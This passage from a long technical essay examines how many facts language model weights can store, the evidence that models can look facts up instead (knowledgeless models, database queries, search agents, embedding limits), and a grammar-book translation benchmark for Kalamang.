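The number of weights therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of people. In the paper's experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Storing these four facts for one person takes about 31 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. With 16-bit weights, the theorem requires at least half a weight per fact.

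The theorem about lookup says that a network of at most eight layers can answer every question about every such table if it can query a database that holds the table. Its number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and doesn't depend on how many people or values there are. The proof describes how to build it. For the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the network works as follows:

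1. Some of its components look for fixed phrases. They recognise "Where was … born?" and record that the attribute is birthplace.
2. The network writes the start of a database query, "FIND birthplace FOR".
3. It copies the name from the question with an *induction head*, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the text it is writing and continues with whatever came next. It can tell where the name ends by counting spaces.
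4. The database returns "Germany", and the network copies that into its answer in the same way.

None of these steps requires any information about Thierry de Sienne. In the notation used earlier, a single W scores perfectly for every table S, so the absence of facts of this kind doesn't imply an absolute ceiling.

The assumptions are strong, though they mostly concern the database and the wording. Questions follow fixed templates, a correctly written query always returns the right value, and questions and answers fit in the context. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. "Unlimited" is strictly too strong, because a context of fixed length can hold only a finite number of different names. This limit hardly matters in practice, since twenty letters allow about 2 × 10²⁸ names.

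### What small models learned

Houliston and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution. They trained two-layer models with 2,000 to 600,000 weights on invented biographies. Some models had to answer from their weights, and others could query a database. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that got at least 95% of them right.

Without the database, each additional fact required about 8.14 more weights. Each fact contained 7.8 bits, so the models stored slightly less than one bit per weight. With the database, the number of weights required also grew at first, but it levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

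Below that point, the models with a database had not learned to use it properly. They had memorised their training facts instead, and when the researchers gave them a new database, they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Only the models trained on more facts learned a general procedure for writing queries that worked on databases they had never seen. So a model trained with a lookup tool may not learn to look things up if memorising is easy enough.

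Smaller models could store the same number of facts when the researchers made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every combination of values is possible. Real facts have many such regularities, so a count of facts overstates how much a model has to store.

### How many weights a fact takes

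Larger experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on synthetic biographies, suggest that well-trained models store about two bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates as high as 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports tests in which the number of facts a small model could store also grew in proportion to its number of weights.

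We can use these estimates to calculate how large a model must be to store a given number of facts. The table assumes 7.8 bits per fact, as in the invented biographies. The second row uses the size of a database that Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues extracted from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026).

| Facts | Weights at 2 bits each | Weights at 3.6 bits each |
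|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 million | 2.2 million |
| 54.6 million | 213 million | 118 million |
| 1 billion | 3.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 100 billion | 390 billion | 217 billion |

By this calculation, the facts from that part of Wikipedia would fit into a model small enough to run on a phone. Actual values often take more than 7.8 bits to store, but even at 30 bits each they would need only about 820 million weights.

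Models of that size recall far less in practice, partly because the two-bit figure assumes ideal training. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that a model may store a fact poorly if it sees the fact fewer than a few hundred times. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that models' recall of scholarly references also depends on frequency. Recall was close to zero for small models and rare topics, rose with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency, and then levelled off. This curve accounted for about 60% of the variation among 16 models. Larger models improved mainly on rarer topics, which matches the gap between popular and rare facts that Ye and colleagues found in OLMo 2.

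*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that adding computation by running a model's layers several times does not change its storage capacity. This fits the results on thinking, which helped models mainly with facts they had already encoded.

### The side effects of adding facts

An organisation that wants an existing model to know its staff directory can store the directory in the model's weights by fine-tuning or teach the model to query it. Houliston and colleagues compared the two methods on six models with 135 million to 8 billion weights, using 500 to 50,000 invented facts. They trained each model until it got at least 95% of the facts right, then tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

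Memorising facts lowered HellaSwag scores, especially in smaller models and when there were more facts to memorise, while learning to query a database left scores almost unchanged. With enough examples, the models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. Memorising took many more steps, and the more facts there were, the longer it took. After training, though, a model that has memorised an answer can give it without waiting for a database.

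Limited capacity seems unlikely to be the main cause of the damage, though the paper attributes the damage partly to it. Fifty thousand facts at 7.8 bits each come to 390,000 bits, which at two bits per weight would take up about 200,000 weights, or 0.15% of the smallest model. Even a completely full model would not have had to lose much to make room for them. More likely, thousands of training steps on one narrow kind of text disturbed weights that the model also used for other purposes. If so, a gentler training method might avoid much of the damage, and the result is better evidence about this way of adding facts than about how many facts a model can hold.

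### Models that have never seen a name

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, withheld facts from models instead of adding them as these experiments do. They trained models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stayed the same within a document but not between documents, so the model could follow a story about someone without learning anything lasting about them. Dates and numbers stayed in, and the software missed 10–13% of the names.

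For each of these knowledgeless models, the researchers trained an ordinary one with the same architecture on the same text with the names left in. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion weights. The table gives accuracy for the largest pair on LAMA, a test of simple factual statements, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
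|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with evidence | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 50.5% | 53.9% |

On LAMA, the evidence added 46 points to the knowledgeless model's score and 6.5 to the ordinary model's, and the knowledgeless model finished slightly ahead. The models' closed-book scores were a poor predictor of this result. The researchers report that the knowledgeless model's closed-book average was just as low when the test questions contained real names, so placeholders such as PERSON184 alone don't explain its low scores.

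The knowledgeless models also did better when they had to rely on a search. Using BM25 to search Wikipedia, a knowledgeless model with 1.7 billion weights scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, while its counterpart scored 35.7. That is a relative gain of 26%. On TriviaQA the scores were 63.4 and 52.8, a gain of 20%. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a claim is true, the gain was only 6%.

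The knowledgeless models' confidence more reliably indicated whether they were right than the ordinary models' confidence did. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is correct. In the pair with the most training data, it was 0.076 for the knowledgeless model and 0.104 for the ordinary one. The knowledgeless model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 80.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary model. The knowledgeless models also declined to answer more often when the evidence was insufficient.

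Part of the advantage in accuracy may come from the placeholders. If the answer is a city and the passage contains only two city placeholders, the model has to choose between two tokens, whereas the ordinary model has to write out a name. Cohen and colleagues also tested the knowledgeless model on text with real names. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its average on commonsense questions barely changed. But these tasks require only a verdict or a choice among options, so they don't show how well the model writes real names.

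The models were also small, trained on at most 20 billion tokens and then fine-tuned separately for each test. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist in models trained on trillions of tokens. The safest conclusion is that, at this scale, a model can lose nearly all its closed-book recall of named things without getting worse at answering questions from a text.

### The cognitive core

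If facts can be stored outside the weights, a developer could build a small model that keeps general competence and looks up the facts it lacks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". Odonnat (2026) ended a talk on the in-tool learning paper with Montaigne's remark that a well-made head is better than a well-filled one, an older version of the same idea.

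In a simple picture, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* divides a model's weights into shares for facts, for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language. Better training methods can shrink the shares for procedures and language, but the share for facts must be large enough to hold the information in them. A cognitive core would save weights by moving most of the facts into a database and keeping the other two shares.

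Zhao and colleagues have come fairly close to building a model that looks up facts instead of storing them. They used a language model to mark facts in Wikipedia text and insert a database lookup before each one. A sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, contains a query for his birth date, followed by the date the database returns and the rest of the sentence. When a model is trained on this text, the loss excludes the returned date, so training does little to make the model memorise it. The loss does include the query, so the model learns to write queries.

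With this method, a model with 382 million weights matched the factual precision of the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, which is about 18 times as large. It did about as well as an ordinary model of its size on five tests of language understanding. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favours the smaller model, because its database comes from Wikipedia and Llama 2 had to store a much wider range of material. Even so, the result strongly suggests that factual accuracy doesn't depend on having the facts in the weights.

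Tools can also take over some calculation. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two Llama models to check additions of three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-weight model became much less accurate as the number of additions grew, while the 3-billion-weight model remained steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference. When it made several attempts at each problem and its answers were checked in a similar way, the smaller model also beat an 8-billion-weight model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

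Kang and colleagues explain this by saying that the small model can't memorise enough sums. They give a proof that a model must store an amount of information that grows with M³ to check additions of numbers below M, and that a tool removes this need. But a model that had learned the rule for addition could check any sum without storing a table of separate facts, so the proof applies only to a model that hasn't learned the rule. The experiment is better read as evidence that a tool can make up for a procedure that the model carries out unreliably.

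### Facts that help a model read

The most serious objection to the cognitive core is that a model can use a fact in a database only if something prompts it to look for that fact. Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's notes, which mention the cholesterol drug simvastatin on one page and a new habit of drinking grapefruit juice on another. Grapefruit juice can raise simvastatin in the blood to a dangerous level. Any medical database would confirm this, but a model that doesn't already associate the two has no particular reason to check. If the association were in its weights, it could affect how the model reads every line of the notes.

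A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary reading. An article may mention Barack Obama in one sentence and "the 44th President" in the next, and the reader has to recognise that both refer to the same person. Cohen and colleagues say that a model that has learned about Obama can predict such phrases more easily, and give this as one reason why their knowledgeless models predicted text less well.

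Their test results nevertheless count somewhat against the objection. A knowledgeless model averaged 65.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while its ordinary counterpart averaged 64.4, although the knowledgeless model did worse at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers also varied the share of recognised names that they replaced. As that share rose from none to all, average closed-book accuracy fell from 34.1% to 2.9%, but the average score on factual questions with evidence rose from 43.1 to 48.1. The score with evidence should have fallen too if facts about named people and places were important for reading.

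However, removing names leaves most background knowledge in place. A model can still learn from text with placeholders that bridges carry traffic, that infections cause fever, and often that one substance interacts with another. The experiment shows that a model can read well without stored facts about who Obama is, but the grapefruit example depends on general knowledge, which the experiment did not remove. Most of the tests also gave the model the relevant passage along with a question, so it rarely had to detect on its own that something was missing.

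A sensible design would probably keep common knowledge in the weights and move only rare facts out. Common knowledge is what a model most needs for reading, because writers leave out what they expect every reader to know. It is also the easiest to store, because training repeats it constantly, and even fairly small models retain much of it. A birth date that appears on one web page is hard to store and seldom helps with reading anything else. If so, the objection limits how small a cognitive core can be, but it isn't a reason to store every fact. The objection is much stronger for specialist work, because the background that experts take for granted is rare in ordinary text.

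### When the weights and the document disagree

A document given to a model may conflict with a fact stored in its weights. Augenstein found that models often ignore the supplied text in such cases, so adding the correct document doesn't guarantee the correct answer. For retrieval, a wrong fact in the weights can therefore be a bigger obstacle than a missing one.

Cohen and colleagues' search experiment gives a rough idea of how often stored facts override retrieved text. After searching, a model had to answer from what it found or decline. On Natural Questions, the ordinary model still gave answers that the evidence did not support 21.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the knowledgeless model. On TriviaQA the rates were 18.7% and 11.4%. The ordinary model also searched less often on Natural Questions, for 41% of questions compared with 56%. Some of the unsupported answers may be misreadings,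 so these rates do not directly measure how often stored facts overrode the text. But the two models differed only in whether their training text contained names, which suggests that stored facts caused a good part of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that users often can't tell where an answer came from. When an ordinary model's search finds nothing useful, the model tends to answer from its weights without any warning. In their system a failed lookup is visible, so the software can report it.

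Always trusting the document would not be right either, since documents contain errors. An illustration in Houliston and colleagues' paper shows a database returning 1998 as the year of someone's birth and the model answering 1988. This is presumably a misprint, but it is a good example of the choice that a model may face. Suppose the weights give 1988 a probability of 90% and divide the rest evenly among 50 other years, so that each has 0.2%. Suppose also that the database is right 95% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the 50 wrong years. There are two ways in which it could have returned 1998:

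- The true year is 1998 and the database is right: 0.2% × 95% = 0.19%.
- The true year is 1988 and the database is wrong in this particular way: 90% × 0.1% = 0.09%.

The model should use the database's answer, which is favoured by odds of about two to one. If the weights gave 1988 a probability of 99%, the same calculation would favour 1988 by about five to one. The right choice therefore depends on whether the model's confidence is justified. A model that is 99% confident in answers that are wrong a tenth of the time will reject many corrections it should accept.

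## Whether a model can find what it does not know

The lookup experiments mostly gave the model a passage containing the answer, or a database that always returned the right value. In ordinary use, the model has to find the passage first. Gaps in its weights may make this harder, because it is difficult to search for something one knows nothing about.

### Meno's puzzle

Plato raised this difficulty around 385 BC in the *Meno*, where Socrates and Meno fail to define virtue. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he knows nothing about. Even if Socrates came across it, Meno adds, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" (Perseids translation). The puzzle is both how to start a search and how to recognise the answer.

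Plato answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to recollect it, which resembles the theory that a prompt can only activate what the weights already hold. A more practical answer is that people rarely start with no relevant knowledge. A note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* links Meno's question to whether knowing is all or nothing, and usually it isn't. Someone who can't name the stone used in the Washington Square Arch still knows that it is a stone and that the arch is in New York, which is enough to write a query and to recognise "Tuckahoe marble" as an answer.

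Harder searches take several rounds, and each result can improve the next query. A search agent is a language model that works this way, reading the results of each search before deciding what to do next. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question whose answer is the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird. The clues included the height of a capitol building and a population growth of 2.1%. One agent, Kimi K2.6, tried candidate states and capitals, checked each against the clues and eventually reached Idaho. It presumably did not know the answer at the start, but its weights supplied places to try. Another agent, GLM 5.1, misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38.

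### Noticing that something is missing

Before it can search, a model has to recognize that it needs to. Its weights must provide a reasonable estimate of how reliable its own answer would be, and sometimes also an association that prompts the search, such as the one between simvastatin and grapefruit juice. Most search benchmarks don't test this step because their prompts combine a hard question with an instruction to search.

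Supplying documents can make a model less likely to notice a gap. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents, but only 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

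### Writing a query for an unfamiliar document

A search is easy when the question and the document use similar words. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,384 questions whose wording often differs from that of the relevant documents. For example, a programmer may describe a task in the rare programming language Pony, while the relevant manual page explains syntax that the description never mentions. Other questions come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For these, the relevant documents are passages that three annotators agreed were helpful, taken from pages that good answers linked to.

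Su and colleagues tested 13 search systems on BRIGHT and scored them with nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents in the first ten results, and more credit the higher they rank. In the formula given in *DecisionRank* (2026), a document in position r contributes its relevance divided by log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the total for an ideal ranking. On a scale of 0 to 100, if only one document is relevant, a system scores 100 for putting it first, 50 for putting it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. One system that scored 59.0 on a standard collection of search tests scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT, where the best system averaged 22.5.

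Su and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to identify the essential problem in each question, work out what a relevant document should contain and draft an answer. Using the resulting text as the query raised scores by up to 12.2 points. BM25 gained the most and became the best system, though it still scored below 30. BM25 only matches words, so its improvement must have come from the words GPT-4 added. Even a wrong draft can help if it contains the right technical terms. The weights therefore don't need to contain the missing fact, as long as they contain enough about the surrounding subject for the model to predict how a document about it would be worded.

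Training a model on documents is not enough to make it able to find them. When Su and colleagues trained GritLM, a search model with about 7 billion weights, on the StackExchange material, its average score barely changed, from 20.5 to 20.4. Scores in some subjects changed much more, with psychology rising 10.8 points and Earth science falling 7.3.

Reordering the search results can also undo the benefit of a good query. Many systems do this with a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate document. In *DecisionRank*, a first search using GPT-4's reasoning scored 30.6 on BRIGHT. Two rerankers that received only the original question lowered the score to 26.6 and 27.2, although the same two raised scores on a set of medical questions by 10 and 12 points. The rerankers may have lacked the connection that GPT-4 had made explicit.

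BRIGHT is better evidence of how hard documents are to find than of how much a model's answers suffer without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7 on the StackExchange questions without documents and 81.8 with documents chosen by annotators. Even perfect retrieval would therefore have added only about four points, probably because the model already knew most of what it needed. The model also graded the answers, so the exact gain is uncertain.

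### What one list of numbers can represent

Some searches fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Many systems represent each document as a single list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Because embeddings have limited length, some sets of documents can't be the top results for any query.

In the simplest case, a retrieval system represents each document by one number. Suppose Ann's profile is 1, Ben's is 2 and Carla's is 3, and the system scores each profile by multiplying its number by the query's number. A positive query ranks Carla first, Ben second and Ann third, and a negative query reverses the order. If Ann and Carla like apples and Ben doesn't, no query returns Ann and Carla as the top two, because Ben always comes second.

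With two numbers per document, the system can place the three profiles at the corners of a triangle, and a query that points away from Ben returns Ann and Carla. Most systems scale every embedding to the same length, which puts two-number embeddings on a circle. If a fourth profile, Dan, is added and the four lie around the circle in the order Ann, Ben, Carla, Dan, no query can rank both Ann and Carla above both Ben and Dan.

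Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Let there be n documents, with d numbers in each embedding. Suppose that for every set of k documents, some query must score all of them above all the rest by at least 2γ. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore can't overlap, and only a limited number of such balls fit into the available space.

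With γ = 0.1 and 100,000 documents, the theorem requires at least 10 numbers per embedding to retrieve every pair of documents, 42 for every set of ten and 2,334 for every set of a thousand. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 numbers per embedding. In practice, embeddings need more numbers than the theorem's minimum. When Weller and colleagues optimised the embeddings directly on the test, they needed more than 18 numbers per embedding to represent every pair from 100 documents, although the theorem requires only 4.

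However, real users don't ask for every possible set, and the theorem covers only a single query. In the example with one number per document, a positive query puts Carla first and a negative query puts Ann first, so a model that searches twice can find both.

To test real systems, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of invented people and asked 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. The embedding systems placed at most about 20% of the correct profiles in their first hundred results, while BM25 placed nearly all of them there. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding system ranked fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly.

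The theorem can't explain the failure on 46 profiles, because Weller and colleagues found that embeddings of 12 numbers are enough for that version, and the systems they tested had at least 1,024. Training evidently didn't teach those systems to use the numbers in the way the task requires. BM25, by contrast, struggles with synonyms. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding systems.

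These are limits of the search engine, which a developer can replace without changing the language model. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that a properly configured BM25 can give an agent enough good candidates if it returns enough results. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets agents search the files directly with terminal commands, without building an index.

### Judging results and knowing when to stop

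A search that returns the right page doesn't help if the model opens a different one. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. Three of the four relevant pages appeared in the results, but the agent opened only a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". To choose well, the model must predict what a page contains from its title and a few lines of text.

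A model also has to judge whether it has read enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* if the information in it supports a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a document that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, but the reader has to know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas. The model therefore needs background knowledge in its weights to recognise an answer, even when the answer comes from the document.

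Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of whether the context was sufficient to answer a question matched human judgments on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, so this part of Meno's puzzle seems manageable for a capable model. Using that judgment well is harder, because models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, and a rule that always declined in such cases would lose those answers. Joren and colleagues believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. They instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10%.

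A sufficient document can still be wrong, since sufficiency requires only a plausible answer. A model that knows little about a subject has little basis for doubting the document, and may also have trouble telling whether a second source is independent of the first.

### Where search agents fail

When a search agent gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to find the evidence, or found it and used it incorrectly. To separate these errors, Liu and Zhu ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were enough to derive each answer. Every agent used the same search engine, which returned five results per query.

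| Agent | Correct answers | Decisive documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The agent with the best answers made the fewest searches, and the one with the worst answers made the most. All the agents used the same search engine, so the differences in what they found must come mainly from their queries. The agents tended to find useful evidence early. Unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but most of the extra searches found nothing new.

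Search failures, in which the agent never retrieved any decisive document, made up 52–64% of errors for five of the six agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. In most of these failures, the agent did not retrieve even a document on the right topic, so its trouble was at the start of the search rather than the last step. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the relevant documents directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. Better search could probably close much of this gap, though the comparison also changes which model reads the documents.

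The comparison on individual questions is more persuasive than the averages. On 366 questions, some agents found a decisive document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

The balance between search and reading errors also depends on the collection. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that the 100,195 documents in BrowseComp-Plus are few compared with the web, and introduces a similar test with 25.6 million Wikipedia documents. When Liu and Zhu ran four of their agents on the open web, search failures made up 68–88% of errors, although a language model rather than human annotators judged the evidence. Reading errors matter more elsewhere. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classified 3,273 errors by agents that used BM25 to search document collections. The agents had the wrong document in 35.7% of cases,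 the wrong page of the right document in 23.0%, and a wrong answer from the right page in 28.8%, and they gave up in the rest. Wrong answers from the right page made up a larger share of stronger models' errors.

### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

These results don't show whether missing knowledge hinders search. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that a strong agent may find more because it writes better queries, or because it knows more and can guess what to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to separate these two explanations.

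Many questions in the older benchmark did not require a search. Without tools, six models answered between 20% and 45% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models did search, more than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that models use search to confirm guesses. But guessing can also be a good way to search, as when Kimi K2.6 tried one state after another. Whether it helps depends on what the model does when a guess fails. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* gives the example of a search for a small ramen shop near Tokyo station. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 might both first try the well-known chain Ichiran. If Ichiran didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 would drop it and return to the clues, while Claude Opus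 4.7 would keep searching for Ichiran.

In a second test, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the collection but left the misleading ones. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. Searching without success evidently made them abandon correct answers they could have given from their weights. This may not always be a fault, since a model also loses marks for declining to give an unsupported answer. It helps explain why Liu and Zhu's agents scored only 2.2% when they missed the evidence, even though models can answer many such questions from memory. Agents that already know an answer are also more likely to find the document that confirms it.

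The most direct test uses 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, all the models scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. People who searched for at least two hours before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem much harder in themselves.

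The fall in scores is a reasonable estimate of how much these models had benefited from knowing the answers or the facts around them. It may be slightly too large, because developers may have tuned their models to questions like those in BrowseComp. Missing facts made search considerably less successful, but the models still found around a third of the answers despite having almost none of them in their weights, which is similar to the human rate. The new questions still relied on a lot of older background knowledge, such as how software vulnerabilities are classified, so the results are little evidence of how well a model could search if it lacked a whole subject.

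### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a perfect search engine can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces, ride bicycles and speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. The economist David Autor later named this *Polanyi's paradox* and described it as an obstacle to automation, because programmers can't write down rules that nobody can state.

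Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody recorded it, not because it is tacit. The staff of a factory may know that one machine jams in damp weather. A model that can ask them can learn this from one question and a one-sentence reply. If nobody knows the answer, the model may be able to run an experiment, for instance by trying different inputs on an undocumented program. The result then enters the context like any other text.

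The number of experiments a model needs to find missing knowledge depends on what each one reveals. For example, suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down. If the lock shows only whether it has opened, finding the right setting can take all 1,024 tries. If it also shows how many switches are correct, a model can flip them one at a time and needs at most 11. The same gap in the weights can therefore take a few experiments to fill or a great many. Each experiment on a chemical or a patient may also take weeks however clever the model is, which would make filling the gap slow but not impossible.

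Tacit knowledge is harder to obtain because asking an expert for the rule doesn't work. The expert can still demonstrate the skill, and a model can study the examples. Language models are evidence that this can succeed, since they learned to write grammatically mostly from sentences rather than stated rules. But training changed their weights to do this, so it doesn't show whether examples in the context can also teach a skill. Some skills also leave little trace in text. A baker judges dough partly by touch, so a written record of what the baker did may omit the most useful information. A model would then need sensors and practice, because search wouldn't supply that information.

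Tacit knowledge can sometimes be written down. Speakers of Kalamang used its grammar long before anyone described it. A linguist worked out the rules by recording and questioning speakers, and the resulting book, which a model can read, contains much that the speakers could not have explained themselves.

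## Learning a language from a grammar book in the prompt

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of it in 2022, and she, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned her work into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (2023). A model receives the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and must then translate 50 new sentences in each direction. *Cartridges* describes the materials in detail.

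To translate a new sentence, a model has to combine words and rules instead of copying an answer from a page. Visser's book teaches the rules through explanations in prose and through more than 1,000 translated examples. The examples carry a *gloss*, in which the linguist labels each part of the sentence. Aycock and colleagues reproduce this one, shown with the linguists' abbreviations written out:

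| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | na | ma | se | nan=i | koyet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | already | fish + object | consume | he | already | consume + linker | finish |

The sentence means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." Its object comes before the verb and carries the ending *-at*. A careful reader could guess that "The fish ate the dog" is *sor se balat na*, although the example includes neither that sentence nor a general rule about objects.

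### How a translation gets its score

Studies of Kalamang mostly use automatic scoring, because few people could judge the translations. The usual measure is chrF++, the scale on which Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 without the book and 34.4 with it. It compares a translation with a reference, as Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConlangBench*, by counting shared runs of one to six characters and of one or two words. Let P be the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation, each averaged over the eight kinds of run. Then

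chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives R more influence than P. An older version, chrF, leaves out the runs of words.

Suppose the reference is *bal se sorat na* ("the dog ate the fish") and a model writes *sor se balat na* ("the fish ate the dog"). Both have 12 letters and four words, so P and R are equal and the score is their common value.

| Kind of run | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 12 | 12 |
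| 2 letters | 8 | 11 |
| 3 letters | 4 | 10 |
| 4 letters | 1 | 9 |
| 5 letters | 0 | 8 |
| 6 letters | 0 | 7 |
| 1 word | 2 | 4 |
| 2 words | 0 | 3 |

The average share is 34.2%, so a translation that reverses who ate whom scores 34.2, almost exactly what Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged with the whole grammar book. Some of Flash's translations may have been better than this, since a correct translation that uses different words from the reference can also score poorly. But chrF++ gives much more credit for the right words than for the right grammar.

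### The comparison with a human learner

The whole grammar did not fit in the context of 2023 models, so Tanzer and colleagues supplied parts of it. Their best score for translation into Kalamang was 45.8 on chrF, compared with 57.0 for a linguist who worked from the same kind of materials, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Google put the entire book into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, and reported a score of 59.1. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google as concluding that the model translates into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

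Researchers disagree about whether Gemini beat the human linguist. Shaw and colleagues call its score of 59.1 better than human, while Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say that the models in both early studies fell short of the human baseline. The difference in scores is too small to settle the question. When Shaw and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the small number of test sentences left an uncertainty of about three points, which is more than the gap between Gemini and the linguist.

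Aycock and colleagues also object to the comparison because the test sentences are short and easy, and because the linguist may have learned from earlier test sentences while translating later ones. Another objection is that Google had its human translator, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rate both the model's translations and their own. But whether the human or the model translated better hardly matters to the question of a ceiling. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 on chrF without any material and about 57 with it, so most of what it could do in Kalamang depended on text it had just read.

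### Examples or explanations

A grammar book might help because it explains the rules or because it contains translated sentences. To find out which, Aycock and colleagues split Visser's book into its examples and its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash separately. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
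| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples as the book prints them | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
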